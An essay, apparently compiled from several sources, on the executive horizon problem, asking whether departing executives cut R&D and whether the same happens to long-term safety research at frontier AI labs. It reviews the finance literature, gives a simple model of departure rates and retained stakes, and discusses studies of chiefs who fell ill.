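# Do departing executives cut long-term safety work at frontier AI labs?

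## How an approaching exit can distort spending

The horizon problem is that executives who expect to leave a company have an incentive to neglect spending that would benefit it after they are gone. Researchers in finance and accounting have written about it since the early 1980s, mostly in relation to research and development (R&D) budgets at American companies, where a new drug may not sell until ten years after the money is spent. Patricia Dechow and Richard Sloan reported in 1991 that chief executives spend less on R&D in their last years in office, but other researchers have found no decline, or an increase.

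The horizon problem could also arise at frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI compete to release better models every few months. Some also fund safety research that nobody expects to be useful until years later. Since 2023, many founders, chief scientists and heads of safety teams have left these labs, and several safety teams have shrunk or closed around the same time. This looks like the horizon problem, but it could easily have another cause, since people also resign because someone has cut their work, and new managers cut projects they inherit.

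### Costs now, benefits later

Economists treat the horizon problem as a kind of agency problem, which arises when one party makes decisions for another and the two want somewhat different things. Here, an executive makes decisions for shareholders, who benefit from a research project whenever its results arrive, while the executive benefits, through pay or credit, mainly while still in the job.

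*Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?* (1992) found that R&D and advertising spending tended to be highest in a chief executive's final years, contrary to the standard prediction that executives cut investment before they leave. The paper derives that prediction from three facts. The average chief executive is close to leaving relative to the time many investments take to pay out, bonuses tied to accounting earnings are an important part of the typical executive's pay, and executives respond to those bonuses in predictable ways.

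Accounting rules add to the temptation. American companies must expense most R&D as they incur it, as KPMG's *Research and development* (2025) confirms, meaning that the whole cost comes off profit in the year they spend the money. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a factory that will last twenty years. It can spread the cost, so that this year's profit falls by about $5 million. If it spends $100 million on researchers, this year's profit falls by $100 million, and cancelling the research puts all of it back. (Companies can sometimes spread the cost of equipment they buy for research, so a lab's chips and its scientists' salaries may reach the accounts at different speeds.)

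In *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed and interviewed more than 400 executives, and 78% admitted to sacrificing long-term value to smooth earnings. According to a news report on the survey, *Survey Finds Profit Pressure Is Leading to Poor Decisions*, about 80% would cut R&D, advertising or maintenance where the harm would only show later, and more than half would delay a project they knew to be profitable. These answers concern earnings targets in general, which also put pressure on a chief executive with ten years left. The difference for a departing chief executive is that someone else will be running the company when the neglected project fails to deliver.

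Shares can shorten an executive's horizon in much the same way, even without an exit. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, studied the quarters in which chief executives' stock and options vest, leaving them free to sell the stock or exercise the options. Boards mostly set those dates years ahead, so they are unlikely to reflect the company's opportunities that quarter. When vesting equity was one standard deviation higher, growth in R&D and capital spending was lower by an annualised 0.2% of total assets, or 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets. Researchers writing for the Frankfurt School, a German business school, found that investment fell sharply at companies that brought option vesting forward. Both results suggest that the key factor is when executives cash out, and leaving the company is one of several ways to do that.

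Concern for reputation could encourage or discourage short-term thinking. *CEO Horizon Problem and Managerial Slack in China* gives the usual account of career concerns: the job market judges managers on near-term performance, so those seeking another post have reason to favour projects with quick returns. Yet Edmans, Fang and Lewellen found that the link between vesting and investment was generally weaker for younger CEOs. Their explanation is that people with long careers ahead suffer more when a company's value erodes later. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how well future employers can trace a late failure back to the person who caused it. *Do Capital Markets Punish Managerial Myopia?* also reports that markets punish short-sighted R&D cuts, which would reduce the gain for a CEO about to sell shares.

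### A simple model

A little arithmetic shows how much each of these things matters. Take a project that costs $1 today and returns B dollars after T years, the payoff delay. In any given year the executive leaves with probability h, the departure rate. The chance of still being in the job when the benefit arrives is then

s = (1 − h)^T

An executive who is still there counts the whole benefit. One who has left counts only a fraction k, the retained stake, which is the share of a later benefit or loss, in money or reputation, that still reaches a person after leaving. On average the executive counts

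s + (1 − s)k

of the benefit, and will approve the project only if B is larger than 1 divided by that share. With no discounting, shareholders would want any project where B is above 1. The size of the bonus drops out: if the executive receives 2% of earnings, both the cost and the benefit shrink to 2% and the comparison stays the same.

The numbers below are illustrative. In the base case, the executive has a one in four chance of leaving each year, the project takes three years to produce its benefit, and an executive who has left still receives a fifth of that benefit.

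| Case | h | T | k | s | Counted share | Return needed on $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 25% | 3 | 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.54 | $1.86 |
| Lower departure rate | 10% | 3 | 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.78 | $1.28 |
| Larger retained stake | 25% | 3 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.94 | $1.06 |
| Shorter payoff delay | 25% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.80 | $1.25 |

So in the base case, a project has to return about 1.9 times its cost before the executive wants it, and projects that would return between 1 and 1.9 times their cost go unfunded. Raising the retained stake to 0.9 nearly closes this gap, even though the executive is just as likely to leave. The counted share can be written as 1 − (1 − s)(1 − k), where 1 − s is the chance of having left and 1 − k is the share lost on leaving. The executive ignores the product of these two, so the distortion nearly disappears if either is close to zero.

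For an executive who has already decided to leave, s is zero for any project that pays off after the leaving date, so the counted share is k. At k = 0.2, such a project would have to return five times its cost to seem worthwhile to the executive. *Are CEOs Myopic?* reaches similar conclusions by simulating CEOs who maximise their total bonuses over their time in office. In the simulation, the distortion gets worse as retirement approaches and as R&D projects take longer to pay off.

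Companies can try to raise k through pay. *Dynamic CEO Compensation*, by Edmans, Gabaix and colleagues, derives the best contract for a chief executive who can lift current results by scrapping worthwhile projects. The contract ties the executive's pay to the company's performance even after retirement, and does so more strongly the more impatient the executive is. If the executive could not lift results this way, pay after retirement would not need to depend on performance. Under this contract, the executive's wealth is held in an account of cash and company stock that pays out gradually, both before and after retirement.

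Laux (2011), in *Stock Option Vesting Conditions, CEO Turnover, and Myopic Investment*, drops the assumption that h is fixed. In his model, a new chief executive divides a dollar between a short-term and a long-term project, and the board replaces the chief if the short-term result is bad. Long vesting periods are meant to encourage long-term thinking, but a chief who is fired forfeits unvested options. This gives the chief a reason to put money into the short-term project to impress the board. Laux's remedy is to let some options vest early but restrict when the chief can exercise them, so that a fired chief still has a stake in the company's long-term value. He expects the problem with new outside hires, and thinks the usual advice about long vesting holds for chiefs whose position is secure.

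A departed executive may keep every vested share and still have a low k for a particular project, because its benefit may never show in the share price. This is especially true of safety work, since preventing an accident is valuable but may produce no visible return. On the other hand, some people at AI labs believe that a badly aligned system (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend) could kill everyone, including them. They would still face that danger after resigning, and for someone who takes it seriously, it could outweigh both pay and reputation.

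### Which safety work pays slowly

Long-term safety work is work whose benefit a lab expects years after it spends the money, staff time or computing power. The standard example has been interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside AI models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that the company and the field have worked on it for several years, and that the hope is to succeed before models become overwhelmingly powerful. Another example is scalable oversight, which Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes as research on aligning models smarter than people. OpenAI's former Superalignment team worked on the same problem. The case for spending on such work now, as given in *Returning to ARC*, a post on the technical safety research site Alignment Forum, is that there is a significant risk that current alignment research will not scale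 to superhuman AI. If that is right, methods that work on today's models could fail later, when there is least time to develop others.

Other safety work brings benefits before the next model release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers fixed tests of a model's behaviour, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* adds sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running models) and safeguards that block dangerous requests. A lab needs these to release a product without embarrassment or more serious harm, and it learns within months whether they worked. With a payoff delay of three months and the other base-case numbers unchanged, the executive wants a return of only $1.06 on the dollar. A departing executive therefore has little reason to cut such work, and a lab's total safety spending could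 rise while its spending on slower work fell.

The boundary has been moving fast lately, though. Many people at the labs think transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, may be only a few years off. The benefit of research on controlling such systems comes when they arrive, so an earlier arrival means a shorter T. If a safety lead used to expect the benefit in six years and now expects it in two, then at h = 25% and k = 0.2 the counted share rises from 0.34 to 0.65, and the return needed falls from about 2.9 times the cost to about 1.5 times.

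There is decent evidence that people at the top of the labs take the prospect of automated AI research seriously. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examines the share-offering document that Anthropic filed in October 2026 and finds that the core business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI. Jack Clark reports that about 1,337 lab employees, including chief scientists and cofounders, signed a statement asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Signing does not commit anyone to a date, but someone who thought automated AI research was decades away would have little reason to sign.

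AI agents can also shorten T directly by doing the research faster. Anthropic has reported early signs that automated alignment post-training (the late stage of training that shapes how a model behaves) could become practical in the near term. It did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The speed-up will probably be uneven. *Alignment is not solved* lists areas where researchers can already measure progress, such as scalable oversight. Those are the natural ones to hand over to agents. Work with no agreed measure may stay slow for longer.

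Slow projects can still be cut. If a safety project needs five more years and the executive in charge expects transformative AI in two, the executive may well conclude that the work will come too late to help and close the project. That executive might also be leaving, but the exit would play no part in the decision.

### When to expect a horizon cut

A horizon cut is a cut that the person leaving makes, because of the coming exit, in a budget that person controls. The incentive turns into a cut only under four conditions:

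- The person expects to leave before the work pays off.
- The person controls the budget, which at an AI lab means staff and compute (the computing power a lab allocates to training, products or research) as much as money.
- Near-term results decide the person's pay or standing.
- The person keeps little stake in what happens afterwards.

A chief executive clearly meets the condition about control, and usually the one about near-term results. Mowshowitz writes that observers were disappointed when Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter of 2026, and that prediction markets marked the company down by roughly 4%, a drop that was small only because the bad news was already out. Such reactions give a chief executive reason to favour whatever helps the next quarter's results. Demand for compute adds to this pressure. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly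 $800 billion and thinks the company will need more, so safety experiments use chips that could otherwise serve customers.

The other two conditions fit a founder badly. A founder who holds a lot of stock and whose name is on the company keeps a large stake after leaving, and may be very hard to remove. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the co-founders gets 50.1% of the votes on general matters. It cannot vote on the directors elected by an independent trust, who will form a majority of the board, but Mowshowitz still expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely. A departure rate of 25% would be far too high for them, though it might be about right for a hired chief executive near the end of a contract.

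Product executives come closer to having an incentive to neglect long-term safety work, because they are judged on launches and revenue, rival companies constantly make them offers, and few people will connect a former head of product with a safety failure three years later. But they do not normally control the safety research budget, although they compete with it for compute and engineers and can drop slow safety projects within their own teams. *Subordinate Executives Horizon and Firm Policies* finds that long-term investment grows faster at companies whose deputies are further from retirement. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the chief executive's time horizon is not the only one that matters.

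The safety lead is the least likely of the three to make a horizon cut. The lead may well expect to leave, but usually works within a budget set by someone more senior. More importantly, the lead's reputation, at this lab and the next, rests on the slow research, so k is high and cutting that work would hurt the lead. A lead whose superiors care only about the next release might still make a weaker version of the cut, quietly moving people from long-range research to release testing before leaving. But when a safety lead leaves and the team's budget has shrunk, someone else probably made the cut.

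### Other reasons why cuts and exits coincide

A cut and a departure can also happen close together for three other reasons. The executive may resign in protest over a cut or a dispute about priorities. Whoever takes over the budget or the team may make the cut after the executive leaves. Or something else, such as a reorganisation, a merger or competitive pressure, may cause both.

| Explanation | Order of events | Who makes the cut |
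|---|---|---|
| Horizon cut | Person comes to expect to leave, then cut, then exit | The person leaving |
| Protest resignation | Cut or dispute, then decision to leave, then exit | Someone else, usually more senior |
| Successor cut | Exit, then cut | Whoever takes over |
| Common cause | Third event, then cut and exit in either order | Anyone |

When a budget cut is followed a few months later by an executive's departure, outsiders can't tell whether the executive made the cut because they expected to leave or resigned in protest against it. To distinguish the two, they would need to know when the executive began to expect to leave, which is usually private. The first explanation remains possible if the executive made the cut after that date. Evidence that they fought the cut and only then started looking for another job rules it out. The date the departure was announced is a poor substitute,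 because people often decide to leave months earlier.

Spending after the departure also helps distinguish a horizon problem from a protest resignation. A successor with many years ahead has no horizon problem and should restore good projects that the departed executive underfunded. After a protest resignation there is less reason to expect a recovery, since the person who made the cut is still in charge. Ramanan and Gong, in *R&D investment, Disclosure and the Horizon Problem*, give an example that fits the horizon pattern. At the drug company Eli Lilly, R&D fell from 20.75% of revenue in 2005 to 18.76% in 2007, around the time the chief executive Sidney Taurel retired, and rose to 21.13% under the next chief executive. But this is one company, and the ratio can fall because revenue grew.

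A common cause of both the departure and the spending cut is the hardest explanation to rule out, because either could come first. Ramanan and Gong cite a 1993 study by Murphy and Zimmerman, which found that R&D before a chief executive's retirement merely followed a general decline in the company's performance and concluded that the same forces probably caused both. At an AI lab, a rival's successful model could lead the lab, within a week, to move compute away from long-range research and push out the people who objected.

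A chief executive who cuts spending before retiring or when shares vest may not be making a mistake. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen consider the possibility that chief executives tend to overinvest and that vesting shares merely curb this. They think this unlikely because they found no improvement in costs or sales growth alongside the cuts, but they could observe only how much companies invested, not directly whether the money was well spent. Ramanan and Gong argue that shareholders may want a retiring chief executive to spend less on R&D, because someone about to leave can talk up a project, hide the bad news and be gone before it comes out. The bigger the project, the more there is to gain from doing so. In their model, R&D falls before retirement even when the chief executive owns the whole company.

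## The 1991 finding that departing chiefs cut R&D, and the attempts to repeat it

The best-known evidence for the horizon problem is Dechow and Sloan (1991), *Executive incentives and the horizon problem*, which studied whether chief executives in their final years cut discretionary spending, such as R&D, to make short-term earnings look better. In industries with large, continuing R&D programmes, chiefs spent less on R&D in their last years in office, and the cuts were smaller when they owned stock in the company.

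Two other findings in Dechow and Sloan's abstract make the result more persuasive. They found no evidence that the lower R&D was associated with poor performance, so the companies do not seem to have cut it because they were in trouble. They also found no matching fall in investments such as new factories, whose cost companies spread over several years. A chief who had lost interest in the future would presumably cut both kinds of spending, whereas one who wanted a good final year would cut R&D, because that raises profit immediately.

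The stock result fits the simple model, since a chief who still holds shares after leaving has a larger retained stake. But chiefs who own a lot of stock could also differ from others in ways that affect R&D. A founder with a large holding, for example, may run a company built around research and never consider cutting it, whatever the shares will be worth after retirement.

### Early studies that found no cut

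Butler and Newman had already looked for a cut in 1989 and found none. According to Lammertink (2022), in the master's thesis *The CEO career horizon problem*, they expected one because a company cannot penalise executives once they have gone, which leaves a chief freest to be selfish in the final year. Liu and Liu (2020), in *CEO horizon problem and characteristics of board of directors and compensation committee*, report that Butler and Newman compared companies whose chiefs were in their final year with a matched set of other companies. Matching helps because a recession that shrinks every research budget in an industry should affect both groups. However, a test limited to the final year could miss a chief who cut research three years before leaving and made no further cut.

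In *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?*, Gibbons and Murphy offered several possible explanations for the high R&D and advertising they saw in chiefs' final years. A rising trend could be part of it, since a chief's last year at a growing company is often the biggest for almost everything. The advertising result is still useful because the benefits of advertising don't last as long as those of R&D. Du and Lin (2011), in *CEO Turnover, Equity-Based Compensation And Firm's Investment Decisions*, cite an estimate of one to five years for advertising and five to ten for R&D. Cutting either one raises this year's profit, but a departing chief has more reason to protect a campaign that pays off before the exit. The horizon problem should therefore hurt R&D more than advertising, but Gibbons and Murphy found that neither suffered.

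Murphy and Zimmerman (1993) made the most thorough early attempt to separate the effects of a chief's exit from those of the company's troubles, in *Financial performance surrounding CEO turnover*. They took their data from *Forbes* magazine's annual pay surveys for 1971 to 1989 and aligned the companies by the year in which the chief changed (year 0), so year −1 is the outgoing chief's last full financial year. According to Du and Lin, departing chiefs did not cut R&D in year −1 or year 0, even relative to the market, and advertising and capital spending did not drop in year −1. The new chiefs cut R&D in years 1 to 4.

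Murphy and Zimmerman found that successors made the cuts, whereas the horizon problem predicts that departing chiefs make them. Annual figures make it easy to confuse the two. If a company's financial year ends in December and the old chief leaves in March, the successor is in charge for nine months of year 0, and a cut made in June will appear to coincide with the exit.

Poor performance also complicates the comparison, because it can both get a chief replaced and shrink the research budget. Murphy and Zimmerman therefore estimated turnover and spending together, in a system of equations that allows each to depend on the other and on performance. They then found no significant link between the year of the change and R&D, advertising or capital spending. They attributed declines in R&D and advertising before a chief left to the company's poor results.

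They also split the sample by company performance. Relative to the market, R&D and advertising from year −1 to year 5 stayed near their levels in years −5 to −2 at companies that had performed well, but fell at poor performers. They then separated routine departures, at normal retirement age, from the rest. Chiefs who retire on schedule know years ahead that they will leave, so if the horizon problem were at work, they should have made the deepest cuts. But in year 0, R&D and advertising were down at poorly performing companies whose chief had left off schedule, and not at healthy companies with a routine retirement.

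The successors' reasons for cutting are less clear. Researchers have often suspected new chiefs of taking a "big bath", loading costs into the first year to blame the predecessor and look better later. A chief doing this would raise R&D at first, since it reduces profit immediately, but Murphy and Zimmerman found that new chiefs spent less on it. This finding and the fact that the falls were at struggling companies suggest ordinary cost-cutting, in which the company was doing badly, the board changed the chief, and the new one saved money.

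The two best-known papers disagree about whether poor performance explains the lower R&D. Murphy and Zimmerman thought it did, but Dechow and Sloan found no link between the two. Dechow and Sloan chose industries that depend on research, where managers may protect it in bad years and an unexplained fall is easier to see. Murphy and Zimmerman's companies came from a general survey of executive pay. Both papers could be right about their own samples, but the horizon problem would then be a feature of research-heavy industries and less general than later writers have often assumed.

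### Comparing companies and following one chief

Cazier (2011), in *Measuring R&D curtailment among short-horizon CEOs*, reviewed this literature and found that the results depended on how researchers had made the comparison. The evidence for a cut came mostly from comparing different companies to see whether those with older or longer-serving chiefs spent less on R&D. Cazier instead followed the same chiefs over time, in a broad sample from the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American companies. He found no evidence that they cut R&D as they approached retirement.

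An invented example shows how the two methods can give different results. Four companies keep the same chief from 2020 to 2023, and none changes its R&D budget as a share of sales.

| Company | Chief's age, 2020 | Chief's age, 2023 | R&D / sales, 2020 | R&D / sales, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | 44 | 47 | 15% | 15% |
| Software company | 48 | 51 | 13% | 13% |
| Food company | 61 | 64 | 3% | 3% |
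| Cement company | 62 | 65 | 1% | 1% |

A researcher who compares the companies in 2023 finds that the two with chiefs near retirement spend an average of 2% of sales on R&D, and the other two 14%. No company has cut its R&D, but the researcher could easily mistake the 12-point gap for an effect of approaching retirement. Even if the two older chiefs had each raised R&D by one percentage point by 2023, their companies would average 3%, and the researcher would still report an 11-point "cut".

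Researchers normally control for industry, which would remove most of the gap in R&D spending between cement companies and chip companies. It would remove less of the gap between two drug companies if one had a young chief and a dozen compounds in trials, and the other had an older chief and a few profitable old medicines.

Cazier identified two factors that distort the comparison between companies. In Lammertink's account, the first is that companies with a lot of R&D tend to hire chiefs with longer careers ahead of them, as in the table. The second is survivorship, because the data on chiefs aged 64 include only those who have lasted that long. If research-heavy companies are more likely to dismiss their chiefs or be bought by rivals, the chiefs still in office at 64 will mostly be running companies that do less research, and R&D will seem to fall with age.

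Lammertink then ran both kinds of test on 290 companies that were in the S&P 500 between 2010 and 2020. A regression that controlled for industry supported the thesis's predictions about how stock and options affect the horizon problem, but comparing each company with itself did not. When the comparison followed each chief within a company, R&D rose rather than fell as the chief's remaining career got shorter. That result is consistent with Cazier's, but it comes from one student's thesis. A chief's remaining career also shrinks by one year every year, so a general rise in R&D over the decade could produce the same pattern unless the regression removes it.

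Following one chief over time has a blind spot of its own. Suppose a board hires a chief at 60 to serve for five years, and the company's research takes seven years to pay off. As far as research is concerned, every year of that chief's tenure is a final year. The chief may underinvest from the first day, and a study that compares year five with year two will find no change. This is not a far-fetched case, given how soon the average chief leaves. Cazier's method can detect a cut that deepens towards the end, but could easily miss spending that was too low throughout. According to Lammertink, Cazier accepts that his results do not rule out horizon effects. (Studies of chiefs who fall seriously ill, or whose contracts have a fixed end date, partly get round the difficulty.)

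A broad sample may also dilute the effect. In Liu and Liu's sample, again from the S&P 1500, R&D was close to zero in a quarter of observations, and the median was about 3% of total assets. A chief whose company spends so little on research can do very little to raise final-year profit by cutting it. If the horizon problem is real but only matters where R&D is large, as it was in Dechow and Sloan's industries, averaging over the whole index would tend to hide it.

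### Pay and boards as a counterweight

Boards may also expect departing chiefs to be tempted to cut R&D and pay them not to. Researchers would then find no cut, even though the chiefs had a reason to make one.

Cheng (2004), in *R&D expenditures and CEO compensation*, tested whether compensation committees, the groups of directors who set executives' pay, tie pay to R&D most closely when the temptation to cut R&D is strongest. That should be when the chief is near retirement, and when the company faces a small loss or a small drop in earnings that a cut could conceal. Cheng found a stronger link between changes in R&D and changes in pay in both situations. According to Liu and Liu, the link was with the value of the chief's yearly option grants, and there was no significant link otherwise. A retiring chief who cut research could therefore expect a smaller grant.

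Cheng found a link between R&D spending and the chief's pay only when the chief might be tempted to cut R&D. Good prospects could lead a company both to spend more on research and to pay its chief more, but they should have that effect in every year. The result is also indirect evidence that the incentive to cut exists, because directors would have little reason to tie pay to R&D at these times if they saw no danger.

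If boards prevent departing chiefs from cutting R&D, the cuts should reappear where boards are weak. Liu and Liu looked for this in 13,606 yearly observations of S&P 1500 companies from 1998 to 2011, and used 5,589 of them to test R&D. About 8% of those 5,589, or some 450, came from a chief's last two years before retirement. Overall, R&D in those years was higher by 0.1% of total assets, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.60).

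Liu and Liu then tested whether R&D before retirement varied with six features of the board, and it did with two. R&D was lower where the chief had more power, measured mainly by the share of directors who had joined the board after the chief took office. One step up on their power index went with a further reduction of 0.3% of assets, when average R&D was about 4%. R&D was also lower where directors had served for a long time, perhaps because they had grown friendly with the chief. The share of independent directors, the size of the board, the number of other boards its members sat on and their stock ownership made no significant difference.

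This evidence is suggestive, but not strong. When researchers test six features, there is a fairly high chance that at least one will look significant by luck. Liu and Liu's regression controls for the industry's average R&D and various company traits, but it doesn't compare each company with its own past, so Cazier's objection applies. Companies with powerful chiefs near retirement might always have spent less on research. Even so, a compensation committee would find it hard to discipline a chief who has appointed most of the directors.

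Fang, He and Conyon, in *The CEO Horizon Problem and Managerial Slack in China*, measured slack, meaning inefficiency and managers' use of company resources for themselves, at listed Chinese companies between 2003 and 2011. Slack rose in a chief's last two years, but it rose less at privately controlled companies than at state-owned ones, and less where the chief owned equity or the board was more independent. Board independence did not matter for R&D in America, and it is hard to know whether the country or the measure accounts for the difference. Slack may be harder for directors to see than a research budget, which companies publish.

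A chief can raise profit in the final year without cutting research by making the estimates in the company's accounts more optimistic, such as the estimate of how many customers will fail to pay. Liu and Liu's review cites Kalyta, who found in 2009 that chiefs did adjust their accounts upwards before retirement when their pensions depended on performance, and Huson and colleagues, who found in 2012 that compensation committees gave less weight to profit of this kind in the years before a chief left voluntarily. Other studies have found no such inflation. If some chiefs do inflate profit this way, R&D budgets will understate how many of them favour short-term results.

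### Stock that outlasts the job

Another remedy, suggested by Dechow and Sloan's result on stock, is to make the chief keep some shares after leaving. Edmans and colleagues, whose ideal contract ties pay to performance beyond retirement, prefer this to clawbacks, in which a company tries to recover a bonus it should not have paid. A clawback is costly and needs a board willing to go after a former chief, but no one has to make a decision if the chief can sell the shares only gradually.

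In their model, a company can spread the reward for a good year over the chief's remaining years, so a chief with twenty years to go needs only a little extra in each. Near retirement, few years remain, so the company has to tie current pay more closely to current results to get the same effort. That also gives the chief more to gain from making those results look better than they are, so the contract has to extend past the chief's departure.

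Marinovic and Varas (2019), in *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short‐Termism*, conclude that even the best pay contract will not eliminate short-termism. In their model, a manager can inflate a performance measure in ways that reduce the company's value. The board wants hard work and as little manipulation as possible, but these aims conflict because pay that rewards results also rewards faking them. The best contract defers pay and releases it at an increasing rate. By the end, the manager's pay is very sensitive to short-term performance, and manipulation gets worse in the final years. The board could prevent more of it, but the lost effort or other harm would outweigh the benefit. If this is right, a cut to R&D before a chief retires does not show that the board was careless.

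Ladika and Sautner offer some evidence from the companies that cut investment after bringing option vesting forward. The cuts were larger where the chief's horizon had shortened more. Soon afterwards the companies reported higher earnings and beat analysts' forecasts more often, and their share prices rose for a while. Over the next year the chiefs exercised 65% more options and sold most of the shares they received.

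Faster vesting also led more chiefs to leave voluntarily, since they no longer had to stay to collect their equity. It was therefore a cause of both the cuts and the exits. Someone who saw only an investment cut followed by a resignation would probably take it for a horizon cut, but the chief may have made the cut to raise the share price before selling, without yet planning to leave.

Getting a chief to plan further ahead could do harm if everyone else still focuses on the short term. *Understanding CEO-Employee compensation dynamics* (2026) uses a computer simulation in which department heads have short-term incentives and the chief looks further ahead. Near the end of the run, the chief has less future to plan for and starts making decisions that suit the department heads, and the company's performance improves. The paper suggests that tying a chief's pay to results after departure may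 be counterproductive at such companies. This conclusion depends heavily on how the simulation defines performance and on the assumption that the department heads' pay stays the same, though changing it too would be the obvious response for a board that wanted long-term work.

### Why shareholders might want less R&D

Ramanan and Gong argue that shareholders may want a retiring chief to spend less on R&D. They start from a puzzle in the usual account, which is why a board would allow a cut that it can see in the company's published R&D spending and has the means to prevent.

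In Ramanan and Gong's model, each research project takes two periods. A chief pays for it in the first and then retires. The successor decides how much effort to put into finishing it, and the revenue comes in the second. Shortly before leaving, the old chief can find out privately how the project is going and choose whether to tell anyone. They assume that whatever the chief announces is true, so the only way to mislead is to keep quiet. If the old chief hides a drug's failure to protect the share price, the successor goes on spending effort on it, and less is wasted if the project is smaller. Eli Lilly's disclosures fit the model. Late in 2007, shortly before Taurel retired, the company published encouraging details of six drugs that it planned to launch by 2011.

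The theory predicts that as retirement approaches, a chief's pay should depend more on R&D directly and less on the share price. Cheng's finding is consistent with the part about R&D, although Cheng interpreted it as boards trying to prevent cuts. Stock ownership is a better test of the two accounts. Dechow and Sloan found that chiefs who owned more stock cut R&D less, as one would expect if the cuts came from neglecting the company's future. In Ramanan and Gong's model, owning stock gives the chief a reason to hide bad news, so owning more would not prevent the decline. The 1991 result therefore fits the usual account better. The theory also tries to explain a decline that Murphy and Zimmerman, and later Cazier, did not find.

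### How far the 1991 finding stands

The claim that chief executives generally cut R&D before they leave is probably wrong. The studies that followed Dechow and Sloan's used different data and methods, and most found no cut or one that poor performance explained. Dechow and Sloan's paper is still much better known than the objections to it. EconPapers, an index of economics research, lists 433 citations of it and 11 of Cazier's, though Cazier's is twenty years newer. Marinovic and Varas cite the 1991 result in their opening paragraph as an example of short-termism.

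Liu and Liu's estimate and its p-value imply a margin of error that would allow an average cut of up to about a tenth of a typical company's R&D. Eli Lilly's ratio fell by roughly that much before Taurel retired, so a decline of that size could be common enough to matter and still go undetected in a test like theirs.

The case for a larger effect is strongest at companies that do a lot of research, like those Dechow and Sloan studied, especially if the chief owns little stock and has appointed most of the directors. No study that follows the same chiefs over time has convincingly shown a cut under those conditions, but the null results from broad samples don't rule one out.

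When a chief is about to retire and nothing else is known, the best guess is that R&D will stay about the same. Poor company performance is a much better reason to expect a cut, and Murphy and Zimmerman's evidence suggests the cut is most likely to come in the new chief's first four years.

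## Illness, expiring contracts and new chiefs as tests

Retirement is a poor test of the horizon problem, partly because it is predictable, which gives the board years to adjust the chief's pay and the chief years to wind down old projects. Chiefs' ages also vary with the kind of company they run, which was Cazier's criticism of the early studies. Finally, the company's prospects can affect when a chief retires, and so which years count as the chief's last. A chief whose products are failing may leave at 61, while one whose research is about to succeed may stay until 68 to see it through.

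A better test needs an event that changes how long a chief expects to stay but does not result from the company's prospects. Ideally the same chief remains in charge, so researchers can compare that person's budgets before and after. A serious illness comes close, as does the end date of an employment contract, which the board and the chief usually agree on years ahead.

### Chiefs who stayed on after an illness or a death

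For *Reductions in CEO Career Horizons and Corporate Policies* (2019), Aktas, Boone and colleagues searched news reports for American CEOs who had fallen seriously ill in office, or whose close relatives had fallen ill or died, between 1992 and 2015. They found 82 cases but dropped 22 because the CEO had only just taken office or was replaced within a year, which left nothing to compare. The remaining 60 were 29 illnesses of the CEO, 29 deaths of a relative and two illnesses of a relative.

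Boards often do not know about these events, so they cannot adjust the chief's pay in response. Sergio Marchionne, who ran Fiat Chrysler, had been treated for cancer for more than a year when he died in 2018, and the company learned of it only afterwards.

The events also look close to random. The company's size, profits and share price did not predict them, and the chief's age predicted them only weakly. Afterwards, the affected chiefs left office at a rate about 31% higher than that of other chiefs.

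Aktas and colleagues matched each company with another of similar size, profitability and market valuation. They compared how spending changed at the two companies from three years before the event to three years after it, or until the chief left. They repeated the comparison with three matched companies instead of one, and with matches chosen a year earlier. The table gives the change relative to the matched companies, in percentage points of total assets.

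| Matching method | R&D | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| One company, matched in the year of the event | −0.75 | −1.84 |
| Three companies, matched in the year of the event | −0.54 | −1.45 |
| One company, matched a year earlier | −0.61 | −1.19 |

The relative size of these cuts depends on how much the companies were spending before them. The paper's introduction gives average R&D as 6.52% of assets and average capital spending as 3.10%, but its tables and later discussion of the results have these figures the other way round. With the tables' averages, which are the correct ones, the main estimates are cuts of about 24% in R&D and 28% in capital spending. With the introduction's averages, they would be about 12% and 59%.

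The R&D result depends on at most about 30 of the 60 companies, because the median company in the sample reported no R&D at all. Among the companies that had R&D to cut, the average cut must have been roughly twice as large as the table shows. Part of the result also comes from the matched companies, whose R&D seems to have risen slightly over the same years.

The affected companies initially spent about twice as much as their matches on both R&D and capital investment. Companies with unusually high spending tend to drift back towards the average whatever happens to their chief. Matching the companies a year earlier removed most of the initial gap in capital spending, and the estimated cut shrank by about a third. The R&D gap remained, so the R&D estimate could still be somewhat too large. Aktas and colleagues chose not to match companies within industries because rivals react to each other's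 spending. A slump in one industry could therefore affect a company but not its match.

Still, both cuts appear in every version of the test, and the same chief made the decisions before and after. This is probably the best evidence that a shorter horizon can lead a chief to spend less on research.

It is less clear that chiefs' shorter horizons caused the cut. Chiefs in the sample could expect about ten more years in office, which implies a departure rate of roughly 10% a year. After the event, that rate was 31% higher, or about 13%. In the simple model's base case, with a three-year payoff delay and a retained stake of 0.2, that increase raises the return a chief needs on $1 only from $1.28 to $1.38, which seems too little to explain a cut of a quarter. But the study pools different kinds of events, so the average may hide large differences. A chief with advanced cancer might expect to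 leave within two years, while the death of an elderly parent might not change a chief's plans at all.

Grief and treatment also take up time and attention. Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2007) studied Danish companies and found that investment, profitability and sales growth fell when a member of the chief's immediate family died. They attributed this to the chief's loss of focus. A distracted chief might start fewer projects without any thought of leaving.

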